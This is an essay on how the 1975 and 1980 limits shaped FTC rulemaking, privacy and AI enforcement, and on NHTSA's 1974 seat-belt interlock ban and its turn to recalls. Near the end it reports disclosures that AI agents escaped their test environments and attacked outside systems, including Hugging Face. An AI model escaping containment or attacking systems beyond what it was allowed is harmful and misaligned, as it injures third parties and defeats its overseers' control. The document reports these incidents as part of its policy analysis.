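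2. send the proposed rule to the same committees 30 days before publishing it (1980)
3. publish the exact text of the proposal, with reasons and any alternatives, once it has reason to believe that the practice is prevalent (a condition Congress added in 1994)
4. issue with the proposal a preliminary regulatory analysis, which sets out the expected benefits and costs of the rule and its alternatives (1980)
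5. take written comments and, if anyone asks, hold an informal hearing before an officer who is independent of the rest of the staff (the independence dates from 1980)
6. allow participants to cross-examine witnesses where the Commission finds a factual dispute that it needs to resolve
7. publish the hearing officer's recommended decision
8. issue the final rule with a statement on how common the practice is, why it is unfair or deceptive and what the rule will do to the economy, along with a final regulatory analysis (the analysis dates from 1980).

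The 1980 Act also restricted the Commission's use of subpoenas in rulemakings and its staff's private contacts with commissioners about a pending rule. Opponents have 60 days to challenge a final rule in a federal appeals court.

Cross-examination worries lawyers most because it sounds like a trial, but the officer can make participants with similar interests share one questioner, or can ask the questions personally. Antonin Scalia, the future Supreme Court justice, then chaired the Administrative Conference, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. He told a sponsor of the 1975 law that factual disputes that call for cross-examination should arise only occasionally. Walters found twelve reported court challenges to Section 18 rules, and none appears to have succeeded on the basis of how the Commission had run its hearings.

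### From sixteen proceedings to almost none

The Commission at first used Section 18 eagerly. Walters counts sixteen rulemakings that it began within sixteen months of the 1975 law, and four more by 1978. It finished few of them. MacLeod and colleagues date eleven of the proposals to 1975, and the Commission eventually dropped nine. Some had weak evidence behind them. The staff concluded that the mobile home rule would have cost buyers twice as much as it might have saved them, and that the record on hearing aids did not show unfairness across the industry.

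After 1980 the Commission started almost no new rules. Instead it amended old ones, published non-binding guides and sued individual companies. From 1985 through 2021 it issued only one new Section 18 rule, on business opportunities, which it had split off from an existing rule on franchises. According to Walters, staff time devoted to rulemaking fell from 89 work-years in 1976 to 25 in 1982 and 12 in 1988.

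### Did the statute cause the silence?

Most observers blame the Section 18 procedure. In 2009 the Commission told Congress that Section 18 was "onerous" and asked for ordinary rulemaking powers instead. The best-known evidence is in *It's Time to Remove the "Mossified" Procedures for FTC Rulemaking* (Lubbers, 2015), which measured how long the Commission's rules had taken. The ten surviving rules from before Section 18 took an average of 2.94 years, compared with 5.57 years for seven rules made under Section 18 and 5.26 years for nine amendments to existing rules. Six rulemakings that produced no rule lasted more than eight years on average.

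Congress has sometimes ordered the Commission to write a particular rule and let it use the ordinary procedure instead of Section 18's. Lubbers found twelve such rules, which took an average of 287 days. One, on labelling recycled oil, took 64 days, whereas amending the franchise rule under Section 18 took ten years. Lubbers also points out that even Gellhorn, a harsh critic of the children's advertising proceeding, later drafted a recommendation that Congress should generally not burden agencies with procedures beyond the ordinary ones, as Section 18 does.

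Walters replies that these averages do not show what caused the delay. When Congress orders a rule, it has already decided the rule is needed and often sets a deadline. The contact lens rule, which took 149 days, had a 180-day deadline and largely copied the statute. Government auditors found that major rules across federal agencies took about four years on average, so 287 days is unusually quick for any agency.

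Some of the delay under Section 18 also came from the Commission's own rules. Congress had never required the Commission to let parties address the commissioners, but in one amendment, on mail-order sales, more than a year passed between two parties' requests to do so and their presentations.

Lubbers's method also widens the gap. He measured Section 18 rules from the advance notice, because the law requires one, but measured the others from the formal proposal. He therefore counted 289 days for a rule on how financial companies under the Commission's jurisdiction protect customers' data, although the Commission had published an advance notice more than 600 days before finishing it. Measuring every rule from the same stage would narrow the gap but probably would not close it.

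Walters attributes the silence to hostile politics and the convictions of the new leadership, and he considers the 1980 additions marginal. He wrote an early version of his article while clerking for Rebecca Slaughter, a commissioner who wanted to revive Section 18 rules. He notes that Pertschuk, as a Senate aide, was the chief architect of the 1975 procedures and meant them to strengthen the Commission. A trade association nevertheless told Congress in 2010 that legislators had passed them to punish the agency for the children's proceeding, which began three years after the law.

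James Miller, whom Reagan made chairman in 1981, had led the transition team that planned the change. The team wrote that the Commission could carry out most of its recommendations under existing law. Muris, who ran consumer protection under Miller, has said that his "side won." At a 2011 conference, Miller said he and his colleagues had tried to prevent "recidivism" after their departure by teaching the career staff to adopt their approach.

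Walters also compares Section 18 rules finished before and after Reagan took office. The three finished before took an average of 2.84 years, and the three finished after took 8.28. The gap is weaker evidence that leadership mattered than it looks, because it is partly an artefact of timing. The Commission had proposed all six rules between 1974 and 1977, so any it finished by 1980 had to be fairly quick, and any still pending in 1982 had to be slow.

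His better evidence is that the Commission also neglected powers that Section 18 did not affect. In 1994 Congress let the Commission write rules on "Made in USA" labels by the ordinary procedure, but it waited 26 years to propose one. It also stopped using its power to seek penalties from companies that it had warned about practices already found unlawful. If the hearings and analyses had been the main obstacle, the Commission would probably have used these easier tools. Leadership and conviction therefore explain more of the forty-year lull in rulemaking than the procedure does. The procedure probably still mattered a little, because it gave a cautious chairman a respectable reason to do nothing.

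### The click-to-cancel rule

The Commission changed course in 2021. That April, a Supreme Court decision took away its usual way of recovering money for consumers in court. This made rules more valuable, because a company that breaks one can owe both refunds and penalties. In July, under its new chair, Lina Khan, the Commission adopted its *Revisions to Rules of Practice* (2021), which limited hearings to five days within a 30-day period and gave the hearing officer 60 days to report. In December it took the first step towards a rule against scammers who impersonate businesses or government agencies, and it finished the rule a little over two years later, in early 2024. The speed supports Walters's argument, although no legitimate industry had reason to spend heavily opposing this rule.

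The subscription rule had much stronger opponents. Since 1973 the Commission had regulated some "negative option" plans, in which a company keeps charging customers until they cancel. In 2024 it extended the old rule and required companies to make cancelling easy. Companies and trade groups sued. On 8 July 2025, six days before the main provisions were due to take effect, the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the whole 2024 rule.

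The dispute was over whether the Commission had to prepare a preliminary regulatory analysis. Because it was amending an existing rule, the Commission had to prepare one only if the change would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. It decided that the effect would be smaller and skipped the analysis. According to Morgan Lewis' *FTC's Click-to-Cancel Rule Vacated Ahead of Planned July 14 Effective Date* (2025), the administrative law judge who held the hearings had found otherwise. Benesch, another law firm, reports that the Commission told the court that the analysis was not required and that omitting it was harmless in any case.

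The Eighth Circuit (2025) acknowledged that many Americans had unknowingly enrolled in subscriptions and kept paying for things they did not want. But it held that the procedural failures were "fatal" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *FTC's Click-to-Cancel Rule Vacated by Federal Appeals Court*, 2025).

The requirement to publish these analyses dates from the 1980 Act. Barnes & Thornburg's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC's Click-to-Cancel Rule Days Before Enforcement* identifies the provision that the Commission violated, and Walters lists the requirement among that Act's changes, as do MacLeod and colleagues. The Act also made the hearing officer independent. Congress's response to the rulemaking of the 1970s therefore helped to overturn a rule 45 years later, because a judge who was free to contradict the Commission made a finding that required it to produce an analysis.

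This is hard to reconcile with Walters's description of the 1980 additions as marginal. Trump had chosen the Commission's chairman by the time of the defeat, but its lawyers still defended the rule in the *Brief of the Federal Trade Commission* (2025), citing "widespread evidence" of unfair and deceptive selling, so a change of conviction does not explain the loss. Under the ordinary procedure, the challengers would have had no analysis requirement to enforce. Presidents have ordered other agencies to prepare similar analyses, but those orders do not let a company sue when an agency fails to prepare one.

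The case also gives little support to the usual view that the procedure makes rules impossible. Walters pointed out in 2022 that courts may not review the content of the preliminary analysis, and can act only if the Commission "has failed entirely" to prepare one. The Commission did fail entirely, after a judge's finding had put it on notice. It lost because it took a shortcut, and could have survived this challenge with a mediocre analysis.

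The challengers had also argued that the rule was too broad and did not define the banned practices specifically enough, so it might have been struck down anyway. The 1973 rule, a federal law on online subscriptions and stricter laws in states such as California and New York remain in force, as Mayer Brown's *Click-to-Cancelled! Eighth Circuit Vacates Federal Trade Commission's Revised Negative Option Rule* (2025) explains. Because the Commission lost over procedure, it kept its power to regulate subscriptions and could propose the same rule again with the analysis included.

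## What the narrowed powers meant for privacy, data security and AI

Millions of Americans went online in the 1990s, when the Commission was writing almost no new rules. Congress passed privacy laws for particular fields, such as banking and children's websites, but never passed a general one. The Commission relied on Section 5 to cover the rest, suing one company at a time and usually settling.

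### Oversight by settlement

The FTC's first internet privacy case, in 1998, was against GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages. The company had misled people about who would see the details they gave when signing up, some of which went to marketers. The case needed no new legal theory, because GeoCities had broken a promise. In 2000 a majority of the commissioners asked Congress for an online privacy law. Muris, who became chairman the next year, dropped the request and put more staff into enforcement.

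The first data security cases were also against companies that had promised to keep data safe. In 2005 the Commission used its unfairness authority against the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club without alleging a broken promise. Thieves had copied customers' card details and made millions of dollars in fraudulent purchases. The case fitted the 1980 unfairness test well because the fraud caused measurable injury and shoppers could not see the weakness in the retailer's network.

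A company that settled normally accepted a 20-year order. Without admitting fault, it agreed to run a privacy or security programme and to pay an outside assessor to check the programme every two years. Breaking the order could bring heavy fines. Facebook paid nothing when it settled in 2011 over misleading privacy promises, but in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged violations of that settlement.

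The Commission thus gained leverage over large companies without a rulemaking. But each order bound only the company that signed it, so others had to infer from the complaints what the Commission expected. The law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog have compared the settlements to common law, which judges build up case by case, but judges had tested very little of the Commission's reasoning. Companies could also avoid deception cases by promising less in their privacy policies, which few people read.

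The Commission had the most trouble acting against practices that cost people no money. It had written in its 1980 policy statement that emotional and other subjective harm would not ordinarily make a practice unfair. Under that standard, it is hard to show that selling the record of a woman's clinic visits injures her unless someone uses it against her. In 2022 the Commission sued Kochava, a company that sold such location data. A federal judge dismissed the complaint because it did not adequately show that injury was likely, then allowed a more detailed version to proceed in 2024.

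### Wyndham and LabMD

Wyndham, a hotel company, refused to settle at first. Hackers had broken into its network three times in 2008 and 2009 and stolen the card details of more than 619,000 customers, leading to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The Commission alleged that Wyndham had stored card numbers in readable text and allowed easily guessed passwords. Wyndham replied that the ban on unfair practices did not cover cybersecurity, and that the Commission had never told companies what security it required.

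The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both arguments in 2015. The judges held that the narrower data security laws Congress had passed for some industries did not remove the Commission's existing power. Wyndham had warned that the Commission would next sue supermarkets for leaving banana peels on the floor, and the judges replied that a supermarket where 619,000 customers fell could hardly expect immunity. They also held that a company needed only to be able to foresee that a court might find its conduct unfair under the statute's own test, and that Wyndham could foresee this after hackers had broken into its systems twice.

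The ruling came before any trial, so it confirmed the Commission's power without deciding whether Wyndham had broken the law. Wyndham settled that December and paid no fine. The 1980 narrowing probably helped the Commission, because a company can estimate whether better security would cost less than the fraud it prevents. Wyndham would have had a stronger complaint about fair notice if the Commission had accused it of being "unscrupulous", as the 1964 criteria allowed.

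LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory in Atlanta, did better. A file-sharing program that an employee had installed on a work computer exposed a file with the personal details of about 9,300 patients. Nobody proved that a criminal had used the data. An administrative law judge dismissed the case in 2015 because the Commission's lawyers had shown only that harm was possible. The commissioners overruled him, holding that exposing medical information was an injury in itself.

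In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit threw out the Commission's order against LabMD. The judges assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's carelessness was unfair, but objected to the remedy. The order required a "reasonably designed" security programme but did not name any practice that LabMD had to stop. If the Commission later accused LabMD of disobeying, a judge would have to invent a standard to decide whether the company had complied. The Commission had used similar language in its settlements for years. Its later orders were more specific and easier to enforce, with requirements such as encryption, staff training and annual reports to the company's board.

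### The loss of refunds

In the 1980s the Commission began asking federal courts to make dishonest companies repay their customers. It relied on a 1973 provision that let it seek a "permanent injunction", an order to stop. For decades judges agreed that they could add refunds to these orders, so the Commission could recover money even where no rule covered the conduct.

In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the provision did not authorise refunds. Customers of the payday lender in the case could borrow $300, expect to repay $390 and end up paying $975. A lower court had ordered the lender's owner to pay about $1.27 billion. The justices read "injunction" to mean an order about future behaviour, and noted that Congress had created another route to refunds in 1975.

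That route is slower. The Commission can sue over the breach of a rule, or it can win a final order in its own administrative process and then go to court. After an order, it must prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. This is difficult to prove against a company with careless security or a novel use of data, though feasible against a swindler. The House voted to restore the lost power in July 2021, but the Senate did not.

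This defeat resulted from the wording of a law passed five years before the children's advertising proceeding began, not from the proceeding itself. But the long absence of rules made the defeat more damaging.

### The 2022 notice on commercial surveillance

In August 2022 the Commission, under Lina Khan, voted 3–2 to publish an advance notice on "commercial surveillance" and data security, the first step in a Section 18 rulemaking. The Commission asked 95 questions, including whether it should limit the data companies collect, whether clicking "I agree" amounts to consent, and what to do about automated decisions that are wrong or discriminatory. It also asked whether rules should limit personalised advertising to children and teenagers.

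It would have been hard to turn those questions into a rule. Section 18 required the Commission to define specific practices and show that they were prevalent, but "commercial surveillance" covered nearly any business with a website. To use its unfairness authority, the Commission also had to show substantial injury, though the victims had often lost no money. And the 1980 Act still barred unfairness rules on advertising to children in any proceeding "substantially similar" to the 1978 one. Advertisers could have argued that this covered limits on personalised advertising.

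The Supreme Court had added another obstacle six weeks earlier, when it relied on the major questions doctrine to reject a broad reading of an environmental law in a case about power stations. Opponents of a national privacy rule would have cited that decision prominently in court. A House committee had also approved a general privacy bill 53–2 that July. Noah Phillips, one of the two dissenting commissioners, argued that legislators should make choices of this size. The other, Christine Wilson, feared that opponents of the bill would use the notice as an excuse to stop it.

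The bill never reached a vote in the full House. The Commission received more than 11,000 comments on its notice but had not published a proposed rule when Khan left in January 2025, and none has followed. In the same years it did finish much narrower rules, against impersonation, fake reviews and hidden fees for event tickets and short-term lodging. The surveillance notice combined every remedy in one proceeding and so took on every possible opponent at once, the same defect Westen regretted in the children's proceeding. Congress punished the agency in 1980 but did not do so this time.

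### How much of this goes back to 1980

| Limit on the Commission | Main origin |
|---|---|
| Usually no fine for a first violation of Section 5 | The design of the original statute |
| Hearings and cross-examination in rulemaking | The 1975 law, before the children's proceeding |
| Published estimates of costs and benefits for new rules | The 1980 Act |
| Little protection against subjective harm | The 1980 policy statement, which Congress largely wrote into law in 1994 |
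| No unfairness rule on children's advertising | The 1980 Act |
| Orders must name specific conduct | *LabMD*, 2018 |
| No refunds through injunctions | *AMG*, 2021, interpreting a 1973 provision |
| No general federal privacy law | Disagreement in Congress |

The lack of a federal privacy law matters most, and the events of 1980 do little to explain it. Bills have failed largely because legislators disagree about whether a federal law should override stricter state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue. The main effect of 1980 on privacy is the narrow idea of injury, which would limit the Commission even if it could write rules as easily as other agencies.

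### Rytr and the first AI cases

Khan's Commission applied the unfairness test to AI products too. In 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly marked customers as shoplifters, and Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for five years. Store staff had followed, searched or publicly accused people because of false matches, a concrete harm that shoppers could not have avoided.

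The case against Rytr, in September 2024, was less clear. Rytr sold an AI writing tool with a feature for reviews and testimonials. A user could type a few words and receive a review with many details the user had never supplied. The Commission argued that this gave people the means to deceive others, and that the feature was unfair because its likely use was to produce fake reviews. The settlement barred Rytr from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews.

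Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, then Republican commissioners, dissented from the Commission's order against Rytr. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson argued unfairness requires proof of substantial and unavoidable injury. Ferguson also thought it wrong to penalise a developer because third parties could misuse a tool with many purposes. The Commission had not identified anyone misled by a Rytr review, so he applied the 1980 test fairly, although the test also covers likely injury. Ferguson became chairman in January 2025, and the Commission cancelled the order that December.

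The reliance on settlements after 1980 had a further drawback. A new majority of commissioners can quickly undo a settlement by a simple vote, while repealing a binding rule takes another rulemaking.

Ferguson continued to act against false claims about AI. Workado, for example, had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate, but in testing it was 53 percent accurate on ordinary text. In April 2026 Ferguson told Congress that the Commission was not a general AI regulator, but less than three months later the Commission claimed a broad role in judging how developers shape their models.

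### The proposed statement on accuracy

The FTC opened its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* for comment on 1 July 2026. President Trump had required the statement in a December 2025 executive order directed against state AI laws. A policy statement explains how an agency understands the law but, unlike a rule, does not bind companies. BCLP, a law firm, found it curious that the Commission asked for comments.

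The Commission contends that AI companies have told customers, openly or by implication, that their systems faithfully pursue the user's goals, so customers expect answers that aim at the truth. By this reasoning, a company that trains its model to pursue some other goal without saying so may be deceiving them. The Commission's example is a developer who distorts factual answers "to correct what the developer believes are 'historical injustices' in the facts".

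A company could avoid liability by disclosing its aims. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the notice would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect, so a line in the terms of service might not qualify. Ordinary errors from the limits of the technology would not count as deception, though misleading customers about how often they occur could. Complying with a state law would not excuse deception, and the Commission says federal law displaces any state law that requires a company to deceive its customers. Its main example is Colorado's AI law.

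Moriarty (2026), a former adviser to Khan, points out in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the FTC's legal theory concerns what companies claim about their models and does not make any particular answer illegal. A company could openly sell a left-wing chatbot. But the Commission treats nearly every AI company as having implicitly promised neutrality, which gives it a possible case against most of them. Moriarty notes that the same logic would cover a chatbot that steered users to products for an advertiser's benefit. That would be a good use of the deception power, and a future Commission could cite the FTC's statement to justify it.

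### Objections in the comments

*Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), a comment from those two groups and EFF, disputes the idea of an unsteered model. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which leaves it unsuitable for many useful tasks. They then train it further, often on people's judgments of which answers are better. Somebody has to decide what counts as better, so there is no neutral version for a developer to depart from. This objection is strong against a general standard of accuracy but weaker against the Commission's narrower example, since a developer can certainly train a model to give a wrong date or a false statistic.

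The three groups also argue that the statement violates the First Amendment, because the Commission would have to decide which answers are accurate and which are ideological. They compare this to an agency telling a newspaper to change its editorial practices or carry a warning. A later Commission could use the same power over what models say about vaccines or the climate. The groups would prefer factual disclosures, such as the standing instructions a developer gives its model.

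The Commission also offers little evidence, citing no survey or complaint data on what users expect. Its own footnotes include xAI's advertising of its chatbot Grok as "truth-seeking" and Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". The groups read these as different promises, which suggests that consumers already have some reason to expect different products.

In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), EPIC, a privacy organisation, argues that only Congress can displace state AI laws, and that a company does not deceive consumers by obeying a law written to protect them. Moriarty finds the Commission's own argument on this point half-hearted, since a company could obey both Colorado and the Commission by disclosing what it does. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations also asked the Commission to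 withdraw the statement.

Other commenters took a middle position. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agreed that state laws raise free speech problems but urged the Commission to be restrained about its own authority. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, accepts that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know about hidden objectives, but thinks parts of the proposal depart from the Commission's usual approach.

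### The comparison with 1978

In Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns*, Keith Fentonmiller, who spent more than two decades as a senior attorney in the Commission's advertising division, compares the statement with the children's proceeding. He sees in both an attempt to control what people watch or read in the name of consumer protection. He also recalls that in 2004 Muris refused to challenge Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced", because judging the news was a task for the public, not a government agency.

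The legal theories of 1978 and 2026 have more in common than Fentonmiller mentions, because in both the deception lies in what the company leaves unsaid. In 1978 the staff argued that a commercial deceives a small child by not disclosing that it is a sales pitch. In 2026 the Commission argues that a chatbot deceives adults when its maker does not disclose that it has other aims. The Commission's reliance on deception in 2026 is partly a result of the narrowing after 1980, because an unfairness case over biased answers would require proof of substantial injury. Moriarty suspects that Ferguson avoided unfairness for this reason. He also points out that in a 1984 case the Commission refused to treat pure silence as deception, since the concept would then have almost no limits.

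The comparison is weaker in other respects. The 1978 proposal could have led to a binding ban, and it threatened industries that had the money to fight it. The 2026 statement would not be binding, and a company could satisfy it with a notice. The present Commission has produced little evidence of harm, whereas the 1978 staff had years of research on children. Pertschuk also faced a Congress that was turning against him, while Ferguson is carrying out a president's order. A backlash on the scale of 1980 is therefore unlikely for now, though it could come from a later Congress or from a court, if the Commission sues a company on this theory.

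The comment period closed on 31 July, and by early December 2026 the Commission did not appear to have adopted a final version.

### Back to single companies

The Commission has since returned to its usual method. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reports that the inquiry opened in the summer. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped their test environments and attacked outside systems. The systems attacked included Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the inquiry also covers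 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and that Ferguson said five days before the confirmation that it was not yet time for new laws.

Section 5 covers some of this conduct. A company that promises safety tests and skips them has deceived its customers. Under the 1980 policy statement, a significant risk of concrete harm can also make a practice unfair, so the Commission can act before the harm occurs. But the injury must fall on consumers, and a break-in at another company's network harms that company first. The 1964 criteria explicitly covered harm to other businesses. Even if the Commission wins, its usual remedy would be an order against one developer.

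### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Trump fired the Commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025 without accusing them of misconduct. Slaughter sued, relying on a 1935 Supreme Court decision about the same agency. In that case, Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed a commissioner whose views he disliked. The Court held unanimously that Congress could protect commissioners from dismissal. It reasoned that their work resembled that of legislators and judges.

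The Trump administration answered that the modern Commission does the work of the executive branch, because it writes binding rules and sues for fines. Congress had added much of this power in the 1970s, so the laws that made the Commission more ambitious also became grounds for arguing that the president should control it. The Court's 6–3 decision for Trump in June 2026 followed a long campaign by conservative lawyers for presidential control of agencies, and a 2020 ruling that the president could dismiss the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The backlash of 1980 had little influence on the decision.

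The accuracy statement shows how an agency can work under these conditions. The president ordered it, and the commissioners approved it 2–0 with no Democrat present. Ferguson said in the FTC's announcement that the final policy would advance Trump's "goal of expanding America's global dominance in artificial intelligence".

People who want an independent commission for AI usually hope to keep technical decisions away from electoral politics. Congress could still create a commission with several members and staggered terms, but if it had powers like the FTC's, a president could probably dismiss any member who disagreed with him. Slow rulemaking would become riskier, because a new president could replace the majority before the commission finished a rule. But a president who wanted strict AI rules could appoint people to write them at once.

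Congress can protect a policy more reliably by writing it into the statute. It can set the safety duties itself, give the agency deadlines that courts will enforce, and let state attorneys general sue when the agency does nothing. A president can replace the commissioners who enforce these duties but cannot repeal the duties without Congress.

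## The seat-belt interlock of 1974 and car safety regulation

Congress cut back the FTC after years of complaints from business. It acted faster against the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety agency, because the complaints came from drivers. Under a NHTSA rule, nearly all 1974 models had an ignition interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats fastened their belts. Congress banned the requirement 14 months after it took effect.

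### How the interlock got into the cars

Congress began federal car safety regulation in 1966 by a unanimous vote. It expected the new regulator to make manufacturers develop equipment they would not have built on their own. New cars had to have seat belts from 1968, but few people wore them. Among drivers of 1968 to 1971 models, 9 to 16 percent wore only a lap belt and 1 to 6 percent wore a shoulder belt as well. NHTSA therefore preferred airbags and automatic belts, known together as passive restraints, which would protect people without any action on their part.

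Passive restraints were slow to arrive, so NHTSA let manufacturers install cheaper devices in the meantime. The first, from January 1972, was a light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if someone set off unbelted. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), drivers silenced it by knotting the belt or leaving it buckled behind them.

The interlock was the industry's idea. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, a 2017 history of NHTSA by the legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst, reports that Lee Iacocca, then at Ford, championed it. NHTSA opposed it and ruled in 1971 that a device that forces the driver to act is not passive. That October, under political pressure and after Ford officials had met President Nixon, the agency included the interlock as an option in a proposal.

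In 1972 a federal appeals court, in a case brought by Chrysler, struck down most of the passive restraint rule because its crash tests were not objective enough. The ruling left the interlock in place, and from 15 August 1973 every new car without automatic protection had to have one. A car company had promoted the interlock as an alternative to airbags, and the agency had resisted it, but critics later treated it as a classic case of an agency going too far.

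### Belt use rose, then fell

The interlock kept the engine from starting unless the driver first sat down and then latched the belt or pulled it out more than four inches. If someone unbuckled on the road, an alarm sounded. Drivers had to belt up just to move the car up the driveway, and a heavy bag of groceries on the passenger seat could register as an unbelted passenger.

NHTSA had hardly tested the device on the public. The Transportation Research Board found only one study that the agency had funded beforehand, and it used rental cars. The interlock did not raise belt use significantly above the level that buzzers achieved, and a third of the drivers said they would disconnect any such system in a car of their own. Later studies of cars on the road found a much larger effect:

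| Where researchers measured belt use | Cars with buzzer and light | Cars with interlock |
|---|---|---|
| Rental cars, before the rule | 49 to 51% of trips | 56% of trips |
| 138 sites in and around six cities | 28% of drivers (1973 models) | 59% of drivers (1974 models) |
| 19 cities, NHTSA study of 1976 | about 28% (1973 models) | about 67% (1974 models) |

The interlock more than doubled belt use at first, but the gain shrank as owners disconnected or bypassed the system. In a NHTSA survey from the late 1970s, reported by Automotive Fleet, overall belt use was about 20 percent, down from 25 percent three years earlier.

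### What Congress did in 1974

Drivers sent Congress so many complaints that, according to Mashaw, members received more letters about the interlock than about the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973, when Nixon forced out the prosecutor investigating Watergate. Supporters of the device estimated that it might save 10,000 lives a year, though that assumed owners would leave it connected. NHTSA, as cited by the Marist Poll, attributes the opposition to the fact that only 11 to 14 percent of Americans wore belts at the time. The rule therefore annoyed most drivers whenever they started a new car.

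President Ford signed the ban on 27 October 1974. It was one part of a larger bill, which the White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 355* (1974) summarised for him. The act did the following:

- It barred NHTSA from requiring an interlock, or a buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds.
- It gave Congress a procedure for vetoing passive restraint rules, as the 1980 Act later did for FTC rules.
- It strengthened recalls, in which a manufacturer must fix a defect in cars it has already sold. Manufacturers now had to make the repairs free, fines doubled, and NHTSA gained powers to demand documents and inspect factories.
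- It ordered safety standards for school buses.

Ford still urged Americans to "buckle up for safety" in his *Statement on Signing the Motor Vehicle and School bus Safety Amendments* (1974).

The limit on buzzers did more lasting harm than the ban on interlocks. NHTSA replaced the interlock with a reminder lasting four to eight seconds. When it tested that reminder in rental cars in Phoenix, 13.1 percent of drivers wore belts, compared with 12.8 percent with no reminder. When safety advocates petitioned for something better in 1998, NHTSA answered that it had no authority to require a longer audible warning. Ford Motor Company then introduced one voluntarily in some of its model-year 2000 vehicles. In 2012 Congress removed the limit on buzzers and let manufacturers use interlocks to meet a standard, but the U.S. Code's *Nonuse of safety belts* still bars NHTSA from requiring them. The easing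 changed little at first. In 2013 NHTSA turned down BMW's request to use an interlock, saying that it needed more research, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*.

Belt use eventually rose through state laws. In 1984 the Transportation Secretary, Elizabeth Dole, ordered automakers to phase in passive restraints, such as airbags, but offered to drop the requirement if states with two-thirds of the population made belt use compulsory. The industry lobbied hard for state laws. Belt use rose from 14 percent in 1984 to 62 percent in 1992, and to 75 percent by 2002. The states never met Dole's condition, so the requirement stayed in force and Americans got airbags as well.

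### From standards to recalls

Mashaw and Harfst argue that NHTSA responded to its early defeats by changing how it regulates. Until 1974 it mostly set standards for new cars, some of which forced manufacturers to develop new technology. By the mid-1980s it had largely stopped setting standards and was ordering or prompting recalls instead. According to NHTSA, no major new standard took effect for passenger cars between 1974 and 1986. Manufacturers recalled about 15 million vehicles from 1966 to 1970 and over 39 million from 1976 to 1980. In 2014 and 2015 they recalled nearly 100 million.

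NHTSA began making rules again around 2000, largely because Congress ordered it to, but the new rules mostly required equipment that manufacturers were already installing. When it set a standard for electronic stability control, which helps a driver keep control in a skid, 98 percent of the systems in use already met it.

The change probably led to more deaths. Vehicle failure, including poor maintenance, caused 2.4 percent of the crashes in a 2008 federal survey, so even a perfect recall programme could prevent few of them. Standards can protect people whatever caused the crash. Seven standards that originated in the early 1970s or before accounted for 97.5 percent of the lives that NHTSA credited its standards with saving in 2002. Seat belts saved most of these lives, however, so the state belt laws deserve much of the credit.

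### Courts, Congress and legal culture

Mashaw and Harfst give the most weight to the courts. Between 1968 and 1978, NHTSA lost six of the ten cases in which judges reviewed its standards. Judges wanted evidence that a technology worked in real use, which the agency could rarely supply for equipment not yet on the market. The courts made recalls easy, however. NHTSA had to show only that a safety-related part had failed in more than a trivial number of cars, and did not have to explain why or prove that anyone had been hurt.

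In their account, Congress reinforced what the courts had begun when its 1974 act restricted standards and strengthened recalls. Presidents from the 1970s on pushed the same way by demanding cost-benefit analysis of new standards but not of recalls. Under Reagan, NHTSA lost nearly a third of its professional staff, and its leaders repeatedly sent proposals back for more study. One administrator kept returning a rule on child-resistant hooks that would have cost a dollar per car, asking for a hook that cost 97 cents.

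Mashaw and Harfst use "legal culture" to explain why all three branches favored the same approach. They argue that Americans distrust government orders issued before any harm occurs, but readily accept punishment and compensation afterwards. This idea fits the evidence on recalls well, but it is harder to test than the claims about particular court cases and statutes because it can account for almost any outcome. The courts did not always obstruct safety rules. In 1983 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the Reagan administration's repeal of the passive restraint rule, which led to Dole's order the following year.

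The law professor Cary Coglianese disputed the whole thesis in testimony to a Senate subcommittee in 2013. He said that NHTSA had kept issuing a substantial number of rules, that companies had challenged few of them, and that recalls had not risen after the court decisions. His figures show a drop, however, from an average of 49 final rule documents a year in 1967–1976 to 19 a year in the following decade. Mashaw and Harfst reply that most of the later rules required little, which a count does not show. They add that the average number of vehicles recalled each year grew by 132 percent between 1966–1985 and 1986–2015, while the number of registered vehicles grew by 64 percent. Their argument about the content of the rules is convincing, but the growth in recalls came too late to show that the court decisions of the 1970s caused it.

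The effect of the interlock is hard to separate from that of the courts, since both defeats came within about two years. The best evidence comes from the political scientist Marissa Golden, who interviewed NHTSA's career staff about a decade later. They still remembered both the court losses and the interlock vividly, and they cared more about avoiding another embarrassment than about issuing many rules. The interlock probably made the agency more cautious, but the court losses affected far more of its work. The 1974 act left the agency's general power to set standards intact.

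### Recalls and crash reports for automated cars

Automated driving has made NHTSA rely on recalls even more. Since the Chrysler decision, a standard has needed a test that gives the same result every time. But a company could program a car to pass a fixed test, so passing would be weak evidence of how the car behaves in traffic. In 2016 NHTSA published voluntary guidelines instead of a standard, and reminded developers that it could still recall unsafe cars.

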